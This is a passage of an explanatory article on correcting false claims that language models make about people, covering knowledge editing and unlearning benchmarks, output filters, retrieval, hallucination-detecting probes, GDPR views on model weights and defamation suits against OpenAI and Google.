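| Facts that follow logically | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead through Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Prince's unrelated facts | His mother is still the same | 37.6% |

The last row is the most worrying for a real person. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. So after one fact about somebody was corrected, the model lost most of the unrelated facts they tested about that person.

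The results for aliases were much better, at 86.8 percent or more for every model and method. But the test used only questions the model could already answer, so it favors aliases that the model had already connected to the subject. Many aliases also contain the main name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does. A maiden name that rarely appeared in the model's training data would be harder. *UniEdit* (2025), a newer benchmark, also tests aliases and adds questions about whether two descriptions refer to the same entity.

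Even when an edit failed one of these tests, the model usually stopped giving its original answer. Among 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA 7B, the model gave the original answer in 20.5 percent of cases, declined to answer in 45 percent, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. If asked about Nora Tilbrook's prison sentence after an edit, a model like this might neither repeat the original claim nor deny that she was sentenced to prison.

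Changing a single fact can also substantially impair a model's recall of unrelated facts when the edited name merely appears in the prompt, as *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports.

Correcting several claims about one person is even harder. In ROME, all facts about Nora Tilbrook share a key, so a second edit replaces the value from the first. The first correction survives only if the new value also encodes it, and ROME's search for that value does not require this. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) treats such edits as a separate task, called same-subject editing. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for this task, which scored 67.3 percent overall on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2 percent after 40.

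### Changing Barack Obama's spouse

One way to keep a person's other facts intact is to include them in the objective. Yona and colleagues tried this with Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. They left the weights alone and instead searched for a list of numbers, δ, to add to the hidden state at his name, in the layer that contains his entity cell. They chose δ to minimize

λ<sub>a</sub>L<sub>a</sub> + λ<sub>p</sub>L<sub>p</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>‖δ‖

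L<sub>a</sub> is small when the model gives the new spouse's name in response to four prompts, such as "Barack Obama is married to". L<sub>p</sub> is small when it still gives the right answers to six other prompts about his birthplace, party, office, daughters, vice president and book. The last term keeps δ small, and the λs set how much each term counts.

The steering changed the model's answer about his spouse, but Yona and colleagues tested it on the same four spouse prompts they had optimized and the same six facts the search had protected. The case therefore doesn't show how the steering affects the model's answers about other facts, or whether the model would still name him as Michelle Obama's husband. It also doesn't show that his entity cell is a good place to edit, because δ can change the whole hidden state, not just that neuron's contribution. It is a single example, and the effect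 disappears when the steering stops.

### When the model writes its own answer

The near-perfect scores for editing come mostly from tests that are too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and used six editing methods to supply the right answers. This is close to what a real correction would involve.

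The usual tests give the model each correct token of the answer before it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, even if it would have started with another name. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. A model that would output "No, but Nora Tilbrook does have a conviction for theft" would pass a test that stopped after "No".

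Yang and colleagues let the model write its whole answer after a normal instruction, and had another model judge it. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, with the last column showing the score after 1,000 edits in a row:

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 61% | 53% |
| ROME | 96% | 59% | 0.1% |
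| MEMIT | 93% | 55% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94% | 33% | 0% |
| WISE | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| GRACE | 98% | 1% | 2% |

The average for a single edit fell from about 96 percent to 38.5 percent. Often the model gave the right answer and then kept generating text, repeating the answer or adding something false. With ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own lowered the score from 78 to 56 percent.

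The same difficulty appears in newer work on longer corrections. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines edits that teach a model a whole passage. Asked about a single fact, Henry Feilden's age when he was elected to the local council, one edited Llama 3.1 model answered 35 instead of the target 25. The paper's proposed method corrected this error.

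### One correction after another

Complaints arrive over time, so a developer can't always handle them in one batch. Successive edits can erase earlier ones and damage the rest of the model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, FT-M kept the most corrections, but after those edits Llama-2-7b-chat answered only 7 percent of unrelated questions correctly in the realistic test. GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights, didn't change unrelated answers but corrected almost nothing.

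A developer who checks only the corrections could miss this damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of a model and an editing method. After 1,000 successive edits, three scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, yet the edits still appeared 100 percent successful. MEMIT ruined a Mistral model but left a Qwen model with a score of about 60 percent, and it is unclear why.

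This part of the problem may be solvable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that batch editing still works with 10,000 edits, and gives a method for adding edits one at a time that produces exactly the same weights as a single batch. A developer could use it to handle each complaint as it came in. The method would still have the other limits of batch editing, including trouble with people who share a name.

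### Making a model forget a person

A developer could instead try to remove everything the model has learned about the accountant, which researchers call unlearning. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test for this with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 200, then tried to make each model forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. According to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), TOFU has become the standard test of unlearning in language models.

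A model that answers wrongly may still contain the right answer, so Maini and colleagues compare probabilities. For each question they compute

truth ratio = average probability of five false answers / probability of the true answer, reworded

after adjusting for the length of each answer. One question asks which genre the author Carmen Montenegro writes in. If "historical fiction" has a probability of 0.4 and the false answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. A model that had never read about her would have less reason to prefer the true answer, so its ratio would tend to be higher.

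They then compare the ratios with those of a model trained only on the remaining authors. Forget quality is the probability, given by a statistical test, of differences at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 means that the test still detects a difference between the models. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

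None of the four methods tested worked well. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make correct answers about the unwanted authors less likely. Two others do the same while trying to preserve the model's answers about the remaining authors, and the last trains the model to answer "I do not know". When the task was to forget just two authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors to forget, some methods reached a high forget quality, but the models became unusable. When asked about the author Raven Marais's plans, one model wrote a few sensible words and then repeated "running".

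The damage was greatest to knowledge similar to what was being removed. As one method made Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got worse quickly, its answers about real authors got worse more slowly, and its answers about the world hardly changed. If the same holds for real people, making a model forget one Norwich accountant would do the most harm to what it has learned about similar people.

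Later methods score better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. This score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two authors supply only 40 questions, few enough that the test can easily miss a real difference.

Even when a model stops giving an answer, the information may remain in its weights. Maini and colleagues cite Patil and colleagues, who found in 2023 that sensitive information can survive in the weights after editing or unlearning. They also cite Shi and colleagues, who found traces of Harry Potter in a model that other researchers had trained to forget him. The patching experiments described earlier also recovered facts that a model had stopped giving after further training.

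TOFU also requires a model to forget more than Nora Tilbrook wants. She wants the model to forget one claim and keep the rest, but Maini and colleagues left forgetting single facts for future work.

### When there is no false fact to remove

In the example so far, the model has a false fact about the accountant in its weights, perhaps from an inaccurate news article, but the same output could have other causes. If the model has merged the two women, the conviction is a true fact about the estate agent, and deleting it would make the model wrong about her. If the model has learned nothing about the accountant, it has no record of a conviction to delete and may have guessed. A user who asks "What is Nora Tilbrook's conviction for?" implies that she has one, and fraud is a plausible crime for an accountant.

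A developer could check for this by changing the name in the question. If the model also produces a fraud conviction for Mabel Thorncroft, an invented Norwich accountant, the claim probably comes from the question or the profession. Asking about Nora Tilbrook repeatedly is less informative, because a model can produce the same guess every time.

Editing can still help, because a method can write a new fact without an old one to replace. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between modifying a fact a model holds and injecting one it lacks. Before editing, GPT-J gave the right answer to only about 26 percent of the prompts in MEMIT's test with 10,000 real facts, so many of those edits probably supplied facts it lacked. A developer could likewise supply the fact that the accountant has no criminal record.

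But somebody has to establish each true fact first, and the edit covers only that fact. It wouldn't help if the next user asked why Nora Tilbrook went bankrupt. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will go on guessing plausible new facts that are likely to be false. A developer can't list in advance every false claim a model might make about everyone it has never learned about.

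Training the model to decline can prevent false claims that nobody has anticipated. But if the developer trains it to decline questions about Nora Tilbrook, it may also stop giving true facts about both the accountant and the estate agent. Maini and colleagues' "I do not know" method also lowered model utility, and when utility recovered during training, the forgetting faded. The developer could instead train the model to decline whenever it lacks a fact, whoever the question is about. That would address the cause of the guess, but the model would have to detect which facts it lacks, and any mistakes would deprive users of correct answers. In the refusal experiments described earlier, making models decline more unanswerable questions also made them decline more answerable ones.

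## Correction outside the weights, and what the law asks

A chatbot is a language model plus the software around it, so a developer can address a false claim without changing the weights. For Nora Tilbrook, the invented Norwich accountant with no convictions, the software could block her name, give the model a reliable document about her, make the model decline questions about names it doesn't recognize, or check names and dates as the model writes them.

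### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API did not get the error, so the block was in the ChatGPT apps, not the model. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes it as a hard-coded filter on the output. Such a filter would catch the name however the user got the model to write it. That would explain why the error appeared even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports.

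Many of the people with these names had complained about false claims. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for it. Accounts differ on how his complaint ended. In a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the journalist Benj Edwards writes that the filter dates from April 2023, after Hood and OpenAI settled. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), reports instead that Hood dropped his plan to sue, mainly because of the cost.

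A filter on a name works whatever caused the false claim, and it doesn't need to identify the person a text is about, so it also blocks text about anyone else with that name. It was unclear which David Mayer ChatGPT's filter was for, and any other David Mayer would have had trouble getting ChatGPT to write a letter in his name. A filter on "Nora Tilbrook" would hide the Hull estate agent's real conviction and the accountant's real job, but would let through a false claim that used the accountant's earlier name, "Nora Penhale".

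OpenAI also accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, according to 報新聞. The person has to explain the error and prove their identity, and OpenAI decides case by case. The proof of identity lets OpenAI know which Nora Tilbrook made the request, but the software still has to determine which one a later user means.

### Supplying a document

Many chatbots can search the web and add what they find to the prompt. This helps most when the model has learned nothing about the person or can't retrieve what it has learned. It seems to have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, reports that ChatGPT no longer gives this answer and that the privacy organisation noyb attributes the change to web search. The same model might still produce the story without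 search.

A retrieval system must identify which person is meant, or it may fetch documents about a namesake. Even with the right documents, the model can attach a fact to the wrong person, as in the merged biographies of the two Dick Hanleys. heise online also mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal, mixing him up with the cases he had covered. A web search might not have helped much, since it would probably have returned his articles about those crimes.

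Something similar happened to two German publishers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When users searched for either company's name with the word "scam", the overview described the company as known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that a court found the overview had confused the publishers with other companies, and ordered Google to remove the statements. The same mistake could happen with individual people.

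### Declining to answer, and flagging invented details

A developer could use a model's familiarity signal to make it decline questions about names it doesn't recognize. This would stop guesses about someone like Michael Batkin, but probably not false claims about a plumber called Michael Jordan, because that name is very familiar to the model. It also wouldn't help the accountant if the model had learned her name from an inaccurate news article.

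In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) check the details of an answer instead. They had models write long answers about subjects such as famous people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labeled each name, date, place or citation as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train a linear probe that reads each token's hidden state near the end of the model and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. A detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The probe runs while the model is writing, so the software can flag a false date as soon as it appears.

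On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored an invented detail higher than a real one 87 percent of the time. A much slower method, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 71 percent. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's result to 90 percent. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of real details by mistake, this version caught 72 percent of the invented ones. In a biography with 16 true details and 4 invented ones, it would catch about three of the invented details and wrongly flag one or two of the true ones.

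Obeso and colleagues tried using the probe to stop an answer as soon as any token scored too high. On short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80 percent and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stopping risky answers made the remaining ones more reliable, but cutting false answers meaningfully also removed about half the correct ones. They consider this impractical.

The labels are also a problem for obscure people. When the web search found too little information to decide, the researchers labeled the detail as invented. A true statement about the land surveyor from the local newspaper could easily get this label, and a probe trained on such labels might learn to flag true facts about anyone with little written about them. The biographical prompts concerned famous people, so the results don't show how often this would happen. The labels also had ordinary mistakes,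 and a human annotator agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50.

The probe works without identifying which person is meant, which limits the errors it can catch. In "Nora Tilbrook was convicted of fraud in 2014", the name, the crime and the year are all real, and the only mistake is that the sentence is about the wrong Nora Tilbrook. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for such errors, though their labels sometimes covered a whole false phrase.

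| Remedy | Errors it can reach | Does it need to know who is meant? |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Any claim that includes the blocked name | No, so it affects namesakes too |
| Retrieved documents | Missing facts, and facts the model fails to retrieve | Yes, to choose the right documents |
| Declining on unfamiliar names | Guesses about people the model has learned nothing about | No, so a famous namesake can defeat it |
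| Flagging invented details | Made-up names, dates and titles | No, so it can miss a real fact about someone else |

### Do the weights contain personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. If the weights contain no personal data, these rights can apply to a chatbot's outputs but not to the model itself.

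That was the position of the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The authority gives the example of "Mia Müller", which a tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It argues that none of these pieces contains information about a person, and that the learned relationships between them reflect patterns of language. In its view, an IP address or an exam answer is different because it refers to a particular person. It accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but says this usually takes a targeted attack requiring disproportionate effort. It concludes that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model, but that people can still demand access, rectification and erasure for a chatbot's input and output.

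The authority is right about the tokens but overlooks what the network does with them. The early layers combine the pieces of a name, and MLP blocks then add facts associated with the whole name. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, a probe could predict nearly all of a person's attributes soon after the name, and general patterns of language couldn't have supplied a particular person's employer and birth date. Users can also get a famous person's birthplace from a model without an attack, just by asking for it.

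In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, rejected the general claim that models are anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Authorities should judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to make two things very unlikely, using any means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

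- extracting personal data about the people in its training data
- obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not

The EDPB adds that a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training can't be anonymous.

The technical evidence supports the EDPB's position better than Hamburg's, at least for people with a lot written about them. The legal definition of personal data also requires much less than a representation of one individual. A bundle of descriptions that fits only one identifiable person would be information relating to that person, whether or not the model passes the harsh update test.

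Hamburg's position is stronger on remedies. The authority says developers can't adjust specific parameters without risking the model's overall functioning. That overstates the risk of a single edit, but successive edits badly damaged some models, and even one correction about a person often disturbed other facts about them. Researchers haven't found a separate record of each person that a developer could correct.

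The EDPB's test also applies to the model as a whole. If personal data about one politician is easy to obtain, the model isn't anonymous, but this doesn't show that it holds anything about Nora Tilbrook. Hamburg's claim may well be true for somebody who never appeared in the training data. But the EDPB says that data obtained from a model can be inaccurate "because statistically inferred", so a false guess might still fall under the GDPR.

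### Two complaints without a decision

noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, in Austria, for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, as Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports. According to heise online, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. Researchers could already edit single facts in a model's weights by then, though not without side effects. The case moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025.

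noyb (2025) filed the second complaint, Holmen's, in Norway on March 20, 2025. He had asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and read that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge, but he does have three sons, and the story was set in his hometown, Trondheim. noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about him. It also suggests a fine.

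The true details could mean that the model had learned something about Holmen, or they could be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and the name is clearly Norwegian. OpenAI could check by asking the same model about invented Norwegian names, as with Mabel Thorncroft. In either case, the weights may not contain a murder story that could be deleted.

In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending with Ireland's authority and had added no entry since June 2025. In October, Jansen and Meyerdierks questioned in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. They think it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that view, the story about Holmen looks like a strong case of personal data, whether or not the weights contained it, because ChatGPT presented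 it as fact.

### Defamation

The US defamation cases also depend more on how readers understand a statement and whether the company was at fault than on what the weights contain. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. On May 19, 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters hadn't shown that the journalist believed it. The ABA Journal reports that the judge also found neither negligence nor "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement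 is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

The technical evidence has little bearing on the finding about readers. It supports both sides of the negligence question. Nobody knows how to eliminate models' false claims about people, but developers can choose how readily a model guesses, and current models differ greatly in this.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether Google is liable.

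Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge declined at this stage to rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming". The evidence gives little support to the idea that a model can do this. Gemma 2 2B gave poor answers when asked which names it recognized, and Qwen2.5-7B often answered that two names did not belong to the same person when its hidden states suggested that they did. Both models are small, but any chatbot can produce a fluent, invented explanation of its own design, just as it can produce an invented biography.

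In *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews kept making false statements about him after he warned the company. Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report based on the court filings, describes the complaint he amended on October 14, 2026. Keene alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, first citing Wikipedia and later adding that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says he complained to Google that month and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologized. He alleges that an overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026, and that others made different false claims about him as late as September. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint when the blog published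 its report.

Google has argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's (2026). In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure.

Google could not have predicted from Keene's complaints every false claim that its system might later make about him. That counts somewhat in Google's favor for the new claims, but much less for a repeated one. Google could have stopped showing overviews for searches on his name, though this would have somewhat disadvantaged other people called James Keene. He also alleges that the Wikipedia article didn't contain the life sentence that the overview attributed to it. If so, software that compared the overview with the article could have caught the error without access to the model's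 weights.
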